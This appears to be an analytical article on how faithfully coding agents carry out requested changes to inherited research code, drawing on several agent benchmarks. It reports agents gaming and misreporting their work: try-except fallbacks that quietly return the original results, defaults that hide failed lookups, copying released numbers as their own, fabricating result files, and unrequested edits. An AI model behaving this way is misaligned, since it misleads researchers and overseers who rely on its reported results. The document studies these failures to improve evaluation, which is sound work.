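# Faithfulness of AI agents that modify existing research code

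## What faithfulness means when the code already exists

Coding agents are language models that work in a loop with tools, such as a file editor and a command line, until they declare a task done. A machine learning researcher can give such an agent the code behind a published paper and have it run an experiment, add a missing piece or test a new idea. The agent's work is faithful if the experiment that finally runs is the one the instruction described. This is hard to establish because most machine learning experiments output a number, and a program can print a believable number even if it ran a different experiment.

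*SUPER* (Bogin, Yang et al., 2024), a benchmark for running research code, describes the loop in its simplest form. At each step the model writes a short thought and an action. The agent framework, which is the software that supplies the tools and the loop, executes the action and adds the output to the history that the model receives at the next step. The loop ends when the agent submits an answer or exhausts its budget. *RExBench* (Edwards, Lee et al., 2025) uses two frameworks, OpenHands and aider. OpenHands lets the model search through files, run shell commands and edit code for up to 250 steps. Aider barely loops in this set-up, because the model picks the files to change from a directory listing and then writes all its edits at once.

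The code behind a paper usually sits in a repository, a folder of scripts, configuration files, data and documentation whose successive versions anyone can compare line by line. The inherited code is the repository as the agent receives it, and the patch is the set of line changes the agent makes. A reader who wants to know what the agent did can start with the patch, which is often short. But the effect of a changed line depends on the code that calls it and the code it calls, most of which is not in the patch.

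Benchmark builders judge the outcome against a gold solution, which is an expert's implementation of the task. For *RExBench*, the expert first checked that the original code still gave the paper's results, then made the requested change and recorded the new numbers. Execution success is the share of attempts whose code runs to the end without error. Final success is the share whose numerical result matches the gold solution's within a set range. Outside a benchmark, as Edwards and colleagues point out, there is no gold solution, so a researcher can see whether the code ran but has to find another way to check whether it did what was asked.

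### Two duties

An agent that modifies inherited code has to make the requested change as described and leave everything else as it was. Leaving the rest alone is part of the experimental method, because the unchanged code is the control condition. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a new optimizer (the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training) improves accuracy. The agent installs the optimizer correctly but also doubles the number of passes over the training data, and accuracy rises by two points. The researcher can't tell from this result whether the optimizer helped.

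"As it was" has to refer to what the code computes, and the text of the code is only a rough guide to that. If an agent changes a default value in a shared configuration file, a script that reads that value will behave differently even though the agent never opened the script. An agent can also move half the functions in a repository to new files without changing any computation. Over-editing, which means changing parts that the instruction did not ask to change, is therefore a matter of degree, ranging from adding clutter to changing the experiment.

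Some choices appear in neither the instruction nor the old code, so neither duty covers them. For instance, a new dataset may need a delimiter token where the old one did not. Bogin and colleagues met this problem when they hired experts to write the gold solutions for *SUPER*. They told the experts to keep default parameters wherever possible and to report every decision the task left open, then added those decisions to the task. Edwards and colleagues specified such choices in advance, for example by naming the library from which the agent should take a correlation function. They concede that this gives the agent more guidance than it would get in real life, where an advisor may say only "How about we try X this time?"

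The rule for *SUPER*'s experts seems sensible for agents too. If the instruction doesn't specify a detail, the agent follows the existing code, and if the code doesn't specify it either, the agent chooses and reports its choice. Without a rule like this, it is unclear what an agent working from a one-line request could be unfaithful to.

### Silent deviation and visible failure

A crash, a time-out or a missing results file is a visible failure, because it is immediately clear that the agent has not done the task. A silent deviation is a departure from the requested method in code that still runs and reports a result. Edwards and colleagues call such cases implicit errors, and they identify them when a run finishes but the number it reports falls outside the gold range. A departure could also leave the number inside the range and pass as a success, though they report seeing no such case.

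An agent can make progress through a task without doing it faithfully. *SUPER* gives partial credit for landmarks, which are lines of output showing that a step such as training has finished. Bogin and colleagues warn that a training script can reach its landmark even with the wrong hyper-parameters (settings, such as the learning rate, that the researcher fixes before training).

Fixing a visible error can also produce code that runs but is wrong. Kim, Wilf and colleagues (2025), in *From Reproduction to Replication*, gave agents research code with functions missing and let them debug their attempts. The first attempt crashed 69.4% of the time. In 29.1% of runs the agent got the code working again, but only 18.6% of runs ended in code that was working and correct, so more than a third of the repaired programs were still wrong. Once the error message is gone, the output may not show that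 the method is still incorrect.

### Three kinds of task

The request that requires the least coding is to run a repository under changed settings. In the opening example of *SUPER*, the agent must train a model with a new optimizer and evaluate it on a custom dataset. It has to install the repository's dependencies, download the data, adapt the data-loading code, deal with an incompatible library version and report the final metrics. The repository already contains almost all of the scientific method, so the agent mostly handles settings and data. A wrong setting seldom causes a crash. If the instruction limits the run to the first ten examples of a dataset and the agent fails to set that limit in the right place, the script will still print an accuracy.

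Other tasks require the agent to supply a function that has been masked, meaning removed from a working solution. *LMR-BENCH* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides a paper, its repository with one or more functions masked, and a description of what each function should do. Kim and colleagues masked 85 functions, averaging about 26 lines, from the repositories of four papers, removing between one and five at a time. Faithfulness has a fairly exact meaning here, because the agent should restore the behaviour of a function that once existed. Kim and colleagues also put an error statement in place of each function and used only functions whose removal made the program fail, so the run visibly fails if the agent leaves a gap untouched.

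In an extension, the agent changes working code to test a hypothesis that the repository was not built to test. *RExBench* consists of twelve such tasks. In one, the agent retrains a model without early stopping, the practice of halting training once performance on held-out data stops improving. In another, it changes how a probe, a small model trained to read information out of a larger one, represents the state of an Othello board. Because the code already runs, an agent that does too little may still deliver a complete run of the original experiment. Extensions are therefore especially prone to edits without effect, which look like the requested change but leave the output as it was.

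All three differ from writing the whole experiment from a paper, which agents do in PaperBench, a benchmark by Starace and colleagues (2025) built on twenty machine learning papers. Yan and colleagues considered that far beyond the agents of 2025, and added that code written from scratch may differ from what the human authors wrote. Kim and colleagues describe a scale from reproduction, where the agent only runs the code, to replication, where it writes everything. Each additional masked function moves a task toward replication. Extensions do not fit on this scale because the code the agent has to write was never in the repository.

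Writing from scratch also removes one of the two duties, because there is no earlier code to preserve. There is therefore no baseline run, meaning a run of the inherited code before any changes, to compare against. The agent wrote every line, so a reader looking for departures from the paper has to check all of the code. With inherited code, the reader has far less new code to check but must understand a good deal of the old code to know what the new lines do.

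### A worked example: WinoDict

Edwards and colleagues print the full instruction for one of their extensions, which builds on WinoDict (Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2023). WinoDict tested whether a language model can learn a new word from a definition in its prompt. It used sentences in which one word settles what a pronoun refers to. In the made-up example "The vase did not fit in the crate because it was too wide," "it" refers to the vase, but changing "wide" to "narrow" would make it refer to the crate. WinoDict replaces the deciding word with an invented one and puts a definition at the end, as in "because it was too dulk. Dulk means large from side to side." Because "dulk" is invented, the model needs the definition to work out what "it" refers to.

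The extension replaces the invented words with real English ones. For example, a sentence might now read "because it was too honest", followed by a statement that "honest" means large from side to side. The model must use this definition instead of the word's usual meaning. The hypothesis is that this is harder than learning the meaning of an invented word, and that the difficulty may depend on how common the real word is.

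The instruction is specific about how to choose the words. A replacement must belong to the same part of speech as the original, and it must take the same inflection, so that a past-tense verb gives way to a past-tense verb. The agent draws the words from four frequency lists based on the British National Corpus and builds three versions of the dataset:

| Group | Nouns, verbs and adverbs | Adjectives |
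|---|---|---|
| Top | 20% most frequent | 35% most frequent |
| Bottom | 20% least frequent | 35% least frequent |
| All | no filter | no filter |

It then runs the experiment on each version and saves three results files, one per group. A single script must do all of this.

The instruction lists some of what must stay fixed: the model (the nine-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2), the five solved examples in each prompt, and the template that places the definition last. Much more must stay fixed without being named, including the sentences themselves, the wording of the definitions and the code that scores the model's answers, because the agent is also told to "keep all aspects of the original repository unchanged unless explicitly specified above".

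The three results files contain scores for real words only, so they can show whether common words are harder to override than rare ones, but not whether real words are harder to override than invented ones. The second comparison needs a baseline run on the invented words with the same model, Gemma 2, and the published study cannot supply one because it is older than that model. The comparison is valid only if the two runs differ in nothing but the words.

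Two departures would each leave a plausible score. Both are illustrations, not cases that Edwards and colleagues observed.

In the first example, the agent doesn't inflect verbs, so it replaces "feared" with "borrow" instead of "borrowed". The script still finishes and writes its three files. Accuracy is somewhat lower than on invented words because the sentences are now ungrammatical. The hypothesis also predicts lower accuracy, so the researcher mistakes the effect of the bug for confirmation.

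In the second illustration, the agent chooses and inflects every word correctly, but while adding the new datasets it also rewords the phrase that introduces each definition to make it clearer. The new wording makes the definitions easier for the model to use. The three frequency groups remain comparable because they all use the new wording. But if the baseline run used the old wording, the comparison with invented words is no longer valid. A real difficulty in overriding known words may look smaller or disappear, and inspecting the three files would not reveal the problem.

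In both cases, the inherited code supplied the sentences, the prompt format and the scoring, any of which an agent could have got wrong if it had written them from the paper. But the code also supplied a working pipeline, which still produced a respectable score after a faulty change. Does inherited code keep an agent to the method it was asked to implement, by settling most of the choices in advance, or does it hide the agent's departures from that method, because the program would have produced a result anyway?

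## The case that existing code keeps agents faithful

The basic argument for starting from existing code is that it already contains many of the decisions an agent would otherwise have to make, so the agent won't get them wrong if it leaves that code unchanged. In the WinoDict extension, these decisions include the prompt format, the scoring, and many smaller details that papers leave out.

Few researchers have argued that existing code keeps agents faithful. The closest statements are reasons for benchmark design choices. Yan and colleagues were concerned that code written from scratch may differ from the human authors' code. They also thought that PaperBench requires so much that its scores give little guidance on how to improve a model, and they objected that a language model does all its grading, without unit tests (small programs that check a function's output on known inputs). Edwards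 and colleagues started from existing code because, they argue, implementing extensions is a critical capability for research agents. That is a reason to measure the skill, but it doesn't show whether existing code makes an agent's work more faithful.

So the view has to be pieced together, and its strongest form relies on four mechanisms. The agent has fewer choices to make, some of its mistakes cause a crash, it can compare its results with those of working code, and a person can review its changes quickly.

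### How old code could hold an agent to the method

Papers often omit details needed to reproduce their results. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026), in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, studied agents that reproduce social science results, and traced failures both to the agents' errors and to details missing from the papers. People run into the same gaps. Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, a benchmark for reproducing machine learning papers, cite a long replication effort that reproduced only 162 of 255 papers without using the authors' code. They list underspecified experimental details, missing code and missing data among the causes that later studies found.

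Small risks of error add up quickly when an agent has many choices to make. Suppose an experiment depends on 30 details that the paper doesn't settle, such as how to shorten long inputs or which examples to drop, and the agent has a 98% chance of getting each one right. It gets all 30 right only 55% of the time. If working code already handles 25 of them correctly and the agent leaves those alone, its chance of getting the other five right is 90%. Those five are probably harder than the rest because they belong to the new method, so the calculation overstates the benefit of existing code. But a mistake in a routine choice, such as how to load the data, can ruin an experiment as badly as a mistake in the new method.

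Even systems built to write code from a paper look for existing code to copy from. In the system described in *AutoReproduce* (2025), one agent lists papers related to the target paper and another selects useful files from their repositories before they start writing. Its developers report better fidelity and execution than earlier systems, including on PaperBench. The system also tests its code as it writes, so the improvement can't be attributed to the borrowed files alone.

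New code must also fit the existing repository. The rest of the program relies on a function's interface, meaning the inputs it accepts and the output it returns. Suppose the agent has to supply a missing loss function, which measures how wrong the model's predictions are during training. The training loop needs one number for each batch of examples. If the agent's function returns a separate number for every example, training typically stops with an error at the first step. An agent that writes the whole program can write a loop and a loss function that are compatible but both wrong.

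The interface constrains only the format of the output, so this check misses wrong values in the correct format. If the original function averaged the losses in a batch and the agent's version adds them up, both return one number and nothing crashes. But with a batch of 32, the agent's loss is 32 times as large, and under a simple optimizer the model's weights move 32 times as far at each step. Benchmark interfaces are also tidier than those a researcher should expect to find. For *LMR-BENCH*, annotators reorganised loose blocks of code into self-contained functions and documented each function's inputs, outputs and dependencies on other files.

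A third advantage is that the researcher can do a baseline run of the original code before the agent changes anything. If this run reproduces the paper's accuracy, the researcher knows that the data, libraries and scoring are in order, so a strange result afterwards probably comes from the patch. Without a baseline run, a mismatch with the paper could come from any line of the program. Working code can also supply reference values for individual functions. Yan and colleagues built about three test cases for each task from inputs and outputs recorded while running the original code.

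Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) used inherited code in this way in ResearchGym, a benchmark that asks agents to invent a better method. They took the repositories of five papers and removed only the method that each paper proposed, keeping the datasets, the evaluation code and the implementations of older methods. An agent running on GPT-5 improved on the older methods in just 1 of 15 evaluations. The inherited code made the failures easy to recognise. If the agent had written its own versions of the older methods, it could have implemented them badly and then appeared to beat them.

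Changes to existing code are also easier to review. In the masking experiments of Kim and colleagues, even an agent that restores five functions adds only about 130 lines. A colleague can read that in one short sitting, which nobody could do with a complete research codebase. A colleague who already knows the repository is also mostly spared the work of understanding the surrounding code.

A short patch makes it easier to judge what the code would do, but the reviewer still needs a log to know that the agent ran it and got the number it reported. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for science, points out that an agent that only wrote plausible code can leave behind the same final repository as one that reproduced a paper's number. Of the systems in the survey, 83% release their code but only 38% release the random seeds and execution traces that would let an outsider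 derive the number again.

### Taking the code away one function at a time

If surrounding code helps agents, they should do worse when some of it is removed. AutoExperiment, Kim and colleagues' masking benchmark, tests this fairly directly. The agent gets the paper, the incomplete repository and the command that runs the experiment, and it passes if the result falls within 5% of the expected value.

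If that margin is relative, an experiment with a correct accuracy of 80% passes with any result from 76% to 84%, so an agent could depart from the method in some ways and still pass.

| Model | One function missing | Two functions missing | Expected for two if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.5% | 9.6% | 13.3% |
| GPT-4o | 35.3% | 8.5% | 12.5% |

Both models are old by now, so the drop in success rate matters more than the rate itself. Part of the drop is inevitable, because an agent will fail more often when it has to get two functions right instead of one. The last column shows how large a drop to expect from that alone, assuming that the chance of restoring a function correctly doesn't depend on whether another function is also missing. The chance of restoring both is then the product of the separate chances. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet this is 0.365 × 0.365 = 0.133,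 or 13.3%, and the observed rate was 9.6%.

This shortfall fits the view that inherited code helps. Each function in a repository contains hints about the others, such as how the program represents its data and what the variable names stand for. When two functions are missing, the agent loses some of the context it would have used to write each one. On this reading, existing code reduces the amount the agent has to write and makes the rest easier to write correctly.

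The evidence for that second benefit is thin. The two sets of tasks differ in the number of tests and the sample of functions as well as the number of gaps, and these differences could raise or lower the expected figure. Suppose half the tasks came from a repository where the agent restores 60% of functions, and half from another where it restores 13%. The average for single functions is still 36.5%. But the functions in a pair come from the same repository, so the expected rate for pairs is the average of 0.60² and 0.13², which is about 19%. If four fifths of the pairs came from the harder repository instead, the expected rate would drop to under 9%, and the observed 9.6% would be slightly better than independence predicts.

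The steep fall from one missing function to two is clear enough, but there is no firm evidence that it is steeper than the extra work would explain. If there was one task for each of the 85 maskable functions, the 36.5% rate means 31 passes. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the true rate would then run from 26% to 47%, and squaring both ends gives a range of 7% to 22% for pairs. The observed rate for pairs is well inside that range.

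### Which failures are silent?

A more basic problem with using pass rates as evidence of faithfulness is that crashes and silent deviations lower them equally. In principle, the whole fall from 36.5% to 9.6% could consist of extra crashes. The agents would then be less useful with two functions missing but no less faithful, since a crashed program doesn't mislead anyone. Silent deviations might even become rarer, because a program that crashes on one function never reports a result distorted by the other.

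Kim and colleagues report that 69.4% of first attempts crashed, which partly supports the idea that existing code turns mistakes into visible failures. The estimate that more than a third of the repaired programs were still wrong is less certain, because it assumes that the 18.6% that ended correct were among the 29.1% that recovered. On that assumption, the remaining 10.5 percentage points, or 36% of the repaired programs, gave a wrong answer.

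But the percentages are given without counts, and it's unclear what each is a share of. If the last two are both shares of all runs, or both of crashed runs, the 36% is correct because the denominator cancels out. It isn't correct if 18.6% is the share of all runs that ended correctly, including those that never crashed. That reading is hard to reconcile with GPT-4o's pass rate of 35.3% on single functions, unless the crash figures also include tasks with more functions missing. So it is likely, but not established, that about a third of repaired programs were wrong.

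To illustrate how much could be hidden, I assume that all three figures are shares of all runs and that they describe the tasks with one missing function, where GPT-4o passed 35.3% of the time. Kim and colleagues don't say either of these things. Correctly repaired programs would account for 18.6 points of the 35.3, leaving 16.7 points for runs that never crashed. Since 30.6% of all runs never crashed, 13.9% would have finished without crashing but given a wrong result. Adding the 10.5% with faulty repairs, 24.4% of all runs would have finished with a wrong result, which is about two in five of the runs that finished. The remaining 40.3% of all runs crashed and never recovered.

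The high crash rate suggests that a lot of bad code fails to run in an existing repository, but it's less clear that the repository is the reason. Programs written from scratch crash too, often because of misspelled names or missing libraries. Kim and colleagues had no condition in which an agent wrote the entire codebase, so nobody can tell how many of the crashes came from a clash with an existing interface.

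An agent also can't learn the correct method from a crash. In the loss function example, the error message shows that training needs a single number, and the agent can remove the error by either adding up the losses or averaging them. One of these repairs changes the experiment, and the agent has to consult the paper or the rest of the code to find out which. Kim and colleagues print one run in which an agent's code crashes and the agent repairs it, but they don't say whether the final result passed. A researcher using an agent outside a benchmark also wouldn't know whether the repaired code was correct.

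### Papers with and without released code

If inherited code keeps agents closer to the method, agents that have to write everything should depart from it more often. Comparing AutoExperiment with PaperBench, whose agents don't get the authors' code, wouldn't test this directly because the two benchmarks' scores measure different things. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) explains that PaperBench uses a rubric to break each replication down into a tree of smaller and smaller requirements. A language model marks each of the smallest ones as passed or failed, and the weighted marks add up to a score for the paper. An agent that does half the work can therefore get about half the marks, while AutoExperiment gives no credit for a program that is half right.

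*PAPERBENCHX* (2026) extends paper reproduction to other disciplines, with 93 tasks. In results from October 2026, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, leads with an average partial score of 59.08%, but it scores above 90% on only 13 tasks (13.98%). Compared with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 36.5% on restoring one function, the average partial score would suggest that reproducing a whole paper is easier, while the share of tasks above 90% would suggest that it is harder. Neither comparison is strong evidence, because the models, the papers and the standards of success are all different.

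Benchmarks that do supply code vary just as widely. In CORE-Bench, agents rerun released code that the benchmark's builders had already found to work, and Salunkhe and colleagues note that recent models have effectively saturated it. *EXP-Bench* (Kon, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a research question and incomplete starter code, but not the paper, and had them design and run the experiment. Leading agents scored 20–35% on individual aspects such as design or implementation, and completed an executable experiment in 0.5% of cases. Existing code evidently doesn't help much when the agent must also work out what the experiment should be.

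*RECLAIM* comes closer to a proper comparison, because the same agents attempt papers with and without released code and are graded the same way. Salunkhe and colleagues selected 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a large machine learning conference. For each paper, they chose one result for the agent to reproduce within a stated tolerance, usually from the experiment that needs the least computing to support the paper's main claim. The agent gets the paper, anything its authors released and limited computing time. A separate language model grades the run from its logs and outputs, and ignores the agent's claims unless they are supported by that evidence. Three people also graded the runs, one person per run, and agreed fairly well with the model on which results the agents had reproduced (an F1 score of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement).

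The strongest agent, running on the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reproduced 14 of 34 papers (41%) that came with code, data and trained weights. It reproduced 9 of 33 papers (27%) that came with code but no weights, where it had to train the model first, and 4 of 33 (12%) that had no released code. Another agent, running on Muse Spark 1.2, did slightly better on papers without code, reproducing 15%.

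These are still success rates, but Salunkhe and colleagues also sorted the runs by what went wrong, which makes it possible to get nearer to faithfulness itself. One of their categories covers runs that carried out a faithful version of the experiment and landed outside the tolerance. Adding these to the successful runs gives a rough count of faithful runs, whether or not the number came out right. Where code was available, there were 60 successes and 61 faithful misses in 268 runs, or 45%. Where it wasn't, there were 13 successes and 15 faithful misses in 132 runs, or 21%. (The totals come from subtracting the published figures for one group of papers from those for all of them.)

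On papers with code but no weights, the agents had to do the training themselves, and at least 45% of runs were still faithful by the same count. The gap therefore doesn't seem to reflect only how easy it is to evaluate an already trained model. This result is the best available evidence that released code keeps agents closer to the method.

The successful runs also show how an agent can use the old code to stay faithful. When one paper's scoring program ran out of memory, the DeepSeek agent rewrote it and checked the new version against the original. Salunkhe and colleagues found this typical of successful runs that patched released code, in which the agent disclosed the patch and showed that it left the graded computation unchanged. On another paper, the same agent replaced a package with its own version and didn't validate it, and the grader disqualified the result. The agent had working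 code to start from in both cases, but it compared its version with the original only in the first.

Running the authors' program does not guarantee success. Of the 73 successful runs, 60 were on papers with released code, and 58 of those used the authors' own entry point, the script that starts the experiment. But 160 of the roughly 200 failed runs on papers with code used it too.

Several things weaken the comparison. Code was not randomly assigned to papers, and researchers who release it may also write clearer papers or study methods that are easier to reproduce. Salunkhe and colleagues add that the models may have seen the released code during training, and a remembered fix would raise scores only for papers with code. Each agent also tried each paper only once. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the difference between papers with everything released and papers without code is statistically clear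 (z = 2.7). The fairer comparison, in which the agent has to train the model either way, gives 9 of 33 against 4 of 33, or only about z = 1.5 by the same test. Claude, GPT and Gemini models were left out because of their cost, so the gap could be smaller or larger for the strongest agents. A cleaner experiment would take papers with code and hide it from half of the agents.

Agents also fail differently when they have released code. Without it, 47% of runs failed because the agent ran the wrong experiment, or because it wrote the method and never checked any part of it against the paper's numbers. With it, 18% failed in these ways. Two other errors together rose from 8% to 13% of runs. In one, the agent measured the wrong artifact, such as a different model or dataset than the result required. In the other, it reported a number from the released files as its own result. That happened nine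 times, and only on papers with released code.

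## The case that existing code hides deviations

An agent that reports a number from the released files substitutes old work for new. The same substitution can happen inside a running program, where it is harder to notice. If a requested change to a working repository fails, the program can fall back on the old behaviour still in the code and return a credible number.

Few researchers argue this directly either. Edwards and colleagues come closest when they warn that plausible-looking code that runs can lead researchers to draw conclusions from a faulty implementation. But they attribute the problem to the agents and don't claim that the repository makes it worse. That part of the argument has to come from the details of four cases they describe. In two, an edit had no effect, and in the other two, an agent changed something it should have left alone.

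### A failed change that returns the old result

One of the edits that had no effect comes from an extension of Mission Impossible (Kallini and colleagues, 2024). The extension compares how well a model learns ordinary English with how well it learns English altered to follow a rule found in no known human language. The agents altered sentences using their parse trees, which are diagrams of how words group into phrases. They used ParentedTree, a class in the Python library nltk that links each phrase to the larger phrase containing it.

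Agents running on Claude 4 Sonnet and on GPT-5 both used the class incorrectly, which raised a Python error. The error would normally have stopped the program, but the agents had put the code inside a try-except block that returned the original paper's parse tree if an error occurred. The script therefore continued with the original tree instead of the altered one.

Edwards and colleagues don't print the code or say what the mistake was. The sketch below illustrates the pattern but isn't either agent's code. It is meant to swap the first two phrases of a sentence.

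```python
def alter(tree):
    try:
        new_tree = ParentedTree.convert(tree)
        first, second = new_tree[0], new_tree[1]
        new_tree[0] = second    # ValueError: this phrase already has a parent
        new_tree[1] = first
        return new_tree
    except ValueError:
        return tree             # the sentence as it was
```

A phrase in a ParentedTree can have only one parent. The marked line fails because the second phrase is still attached in its old position. Every sentence that begins with two phrases triggers this error, but the try-except block catches it and the function returns the sentence unchanged. Without that block, the program would have stopped at the first such sentence and shown the faulty line.

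If this happened throughout the dataset, the "altered" English would be identical to ordinary English. A model would learn both equally well, and the researcher would conclude that the strange rule doesn't make English harder to learn. That finding would be publishable, and nothing in the output would look wrong.

The other edit that had no effect involves radon, a library that measures the complexity of Python code. An agent running on GPT-5 wrote code that read the wrong part of radon's output and used a default value of 0.0 when it found no function there. The final results were identical to the original paper's.

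Edwards and colleagues don't name the task, but it was almost certainly the extension of Explain then Translate (Tang and colleagues, 2023), the only one of the twelve tasks that requires cyclomatic complexity. This measure counts the independent paths through code. A function with no branches has one path, so the lowest possible score is 1, but the rest of the program accepted 0.0 as an ordinary number. It's not clear how the zeros reproduced the original results. One simple possibility is that the program added the new score to an existing measure of difficulty, which adding zero would leave unchanged.

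A default value can hide a failed lookup as effectively as an exception handler can hide a crash. No exception occurred in the radon case, so a reviewer who searched the patch for exception handlers would not have found the problem.

An edit that doesn't take effect biases the research toward finding that the change made no difference. Real changes often make no difference, so this finding looks plausible. A researcher who gets the original numbers back may even feel reassured that the agent broke nothing.

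A partial fallback is harder to spot than a complete one. Suppose a model in the WinoDict extension scores 70% on invented words and would score 60% on real ones. The agent's code can't inflect 40% of the real words, and in those sentences it keeps the invented word. If the affected sentences are no easier or harder than the rest, the model scores 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 70 = 64%, so the measured difference is six points instead of ten. Comparing the result with a baseline run would expose a complete fallback, because the two scores would match, but here they differ in the direction the hypothesis predicts.

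### Would the same thing happen without inherited code?

In both cases the agent wrote the fallback itself; neither the exception handler nor the default of 0.0 came from the repository. The agent also didn't need inherited code to have an unaltered parse tree available, because any program that alters a sentence starts with the unaltered one. An agent that wrote the Mission Impossible experiment from scratch could have made the same mistake and hidden it the same way.

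Agents do add fallbacks to new programs. *Evolving Programmatic Skill Networks* (2026) describes a system in which a model writes and revises small programs for a game. One program for collecting flint dug for gravel by a makeshift method if the standard digging routine was unavailable. This bypassed the routine's usual error handling, so the failure didn't reach the rest of the system. The revised program stopped with an error instead.

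Agents may also invent a result when they have nothing to compute it from. In *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026), coding agents needed data from a service that refused them access. The agent running on Qwen3-8B still wrote a result file, necessarily fabricated, in two of six runs, and the one on the larger Qwen3-32B did so in three of six. When an added software layer changed how the error reached the model, the agents reported the problem in all 12 runs and wrote no file. The samples are tiny, but they suggest that an agent's response to an error depends partly on how the error is presented.

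So a silent fallback can happen without inherited code, but inherited code makes the result more credible. When a program falls back on the old method, its numbers come from a method that works and may match a published table, whereas an invented result would look right only by luck. A researcher also has less reason to suspect a pipeline that gave the right answer last week. This seems to me the strongest version of the argument, but it depends on how people read results, which none of these studies tested.

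The benchmark may also have encouraged defensive code, because Edwards and colleagues disabled Python for all their agents, which could edit the experiment but not run it. An agent that can't test a line has some reason to guard against its failure. Running the script might not have helped in these two cases, however, because the exception handler suppressed the error message and there was no message in the radon case.

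### How often agents swallow errors

The RExBench cases show that the mechanism exists, but not how common it is. Edwards and colleagues chose them as examples and don't say how many patches contained a fallback. The success rates on Explain then Translate give a small clue. The agent running on OpenHands and GPT-5 made 15 attempts, five without hints and ten with hints about the solution. Thirteen gave the right result, one failed to run, and one ran but gave a wrong result, which is the radon error if that error belongs to this set.

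Larger studies have looked for similar habits in ordinary software. Parris (2026), in *AIRA*, compared 955 human-written files with 955 files from pull requests (proposed sets of changes to a repository) attributed to AI agents. He matched the two groups on programming language and file size and took at most four human-written files from any repository. A scanner with fixed rules then searched the files for code that could conceal a failure.

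| Finding | AI-attributed files | Human-written files |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptions suppressed or neutralised | 263 | 185 |
| Fallbacks scattered through the code | 33 | 35 |
| High-severity findings of all kinds, per file | 0.435 | 0.242 |

The AI-attributed files had about 42% more findings of suppressed exceptions, but no more findings of scattered fallbacks. Fallbacks make the RExBench cases so misleading because a handler that catches an error and fills the gap in the results with the old method's output changes the conclusion. Leaving the gap would only be a nuisance. These figures therefore support the part of the mechanism in which errors are suppressed, but not the part in which old output replaces the missing results.

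Parris suggests that training is responsible. If the people who rate a model's code penalise a crash more than a wrong answer, the model may learn to avoid crashes at the expense of correctness. This is plausible and would apply equally to research code. But he does not test it directly, and he leaves a comparison of models before and after such training to future work.

The scanner's results also call for caution because its rules are rough and some of the code it flags is deliberate and harmless. It can't identify who wrote a flagged line, and a file from an agent's pull request may contain older human code. In an earlier pilot with 300 files in each group, Python files showed no difference between AI and human authors, but in the larger comparison, AI-attributed Python files had more than twice as many high-severity findings. This disagreement matters because most machine learning research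 uses Python.

Tests often don't run error-handling code. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,882 pull requests from five coding agents. Error-handling code was the most consistently under-tested, and the untested share reached 81.0% in Python and 86.0% in Java. The agents changed tests in only about half of the pull requests that changed tested code. A bad fallback can therefore go unnoticed even when every test passes, because none of the tests runs it.

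Based on these studies, agents working in research repositories will likely sometimes write code that suppresses errors. The studies don't show that existing code makes this more frequent, because none of them compares agents that extend a repository with agents that start from scratch.

### Changes that nobody asked for

An agent can also make the requested change correctly and then spoil the experiment by editing more than it needed to. Edwards and colleagues found that many of the harder-to-debug silent deviations arose this way. Of the 24 errors whose difficulty they estimated, 16 needed only a small local fix and eight needed broader revisions.

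In the Re-reading extension, the agent had to test a prompting method in which the model reads each question twice (Xu and colleagues, 2024). The new test used multi-step arithmetic problems. The agent running on Claude 4 Sonnet made an unnecessary change to a metadata field in a configuration file. A reviewer could easily miss the change, because metadata usually describes an experiment without affecting it. But in one experimental setting, the program inserted this field into the model's input.

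The Re-reading study investigates prompt wording, so the agent's edit changed the experimental treatment. To a reader of the patch, it would look like a change to a label. Edwards and colleagues don't report how much the edit changed the score. The agent ran to completion in 13 of its 15 attempts at the task and never got the right result, but those failures may have had other causes.

In the VariErr-NLI extension, the agent has to train a model that categorises annotations. The agent running on GPT-5 changed the path of an output file that the scoring scripts needed. The scripts couldn't find the results, so the benchmark recorded a visible failure regardless of how well the training had gone.

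Outside a benchmark, the altered path could be more dangerous. In a hypothetical case, the researcher has done a baseline run, which is good practice and one of the main advantages of inherited code, and its output is still at the old path. The agent's program saves the new results somewhere else, so the scoring script opens the old file and calculates a valid score for the baseline instead of the new experiment. That one leftover file is enough to turn a visible failure into a silent one.

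Several studies from 2026 measure over-editing in general software. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) analysed 7,660 successful runs by 18 models. They divided each patch into blocks of adjacent changed lines, removed the blocks one at a time and reran the task's tests. They counted a block as unneeded if the tests still passed without it.

Most of the runs came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 Python coding tasks. On average, 11% of the code blocks in a patch for these tasks were unneeded. Goel and colleagues had a language model write short scripts that called the code with and without each unneeded block. Of the blocks tested this way, 89% changed the program's behaviour, for instance by raising or suppressing an exception. The rest were mostly harmless guards and duplicate checks. In a research repository, a behaviour change that no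 test detects could alter the control condition.

Little of the unneeded code was left over from debugging. Only 154 of the 3,987 blocks came from steps in which the agent was exploring or debugging, while 83% came from steps in which it was writing the fix. Asking the models to justify every change in their own patches caught only about a third of the unneeded code.

By the same tests, about 14% of the code blocks in an average human developer's patch were also unneeded, slightly more than in the agents' patches. Under a stricter standard that also covers how the program behaves, the agents did 4.5 percentage points worse than the developers. But that standard uses the developer's patch as its reference, which gives developers an advantage, so it is unclear whether agents over-edit more than people do.

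In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) inserted one or two small faults into each of 400 short, correct Python functions, so they knew the smallest possible repair. In half of the tasks, that repair changed a single token, such as an operator or a name. For one function that needed a one-line repair, GPT-5.4 added 60 lines, including input checks and code to filter out missing values. The longer version passed the same tests. In an evaluation script, filtering out missing values could change which examples count toward the reported accuracy.

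Zhu and colleagues sorted 530 passing repairs with a lot of unnecessary editing into overlapping categories, so the shares add up to more than 100%. The last column lists possible consequences for an experiment, which the study did not test.

| What the model did | Share of the 530 repairs | Possible consequence in research code |
|---|---|---|
| Added broad checks or fallbacks | 64.2% | A default value replaces a crash |
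| Solved the task again instead of repairing it | 63.2% | The old method no longer works as published |
| Changed outputs or side effects | 34.7% | A later script reads different data |
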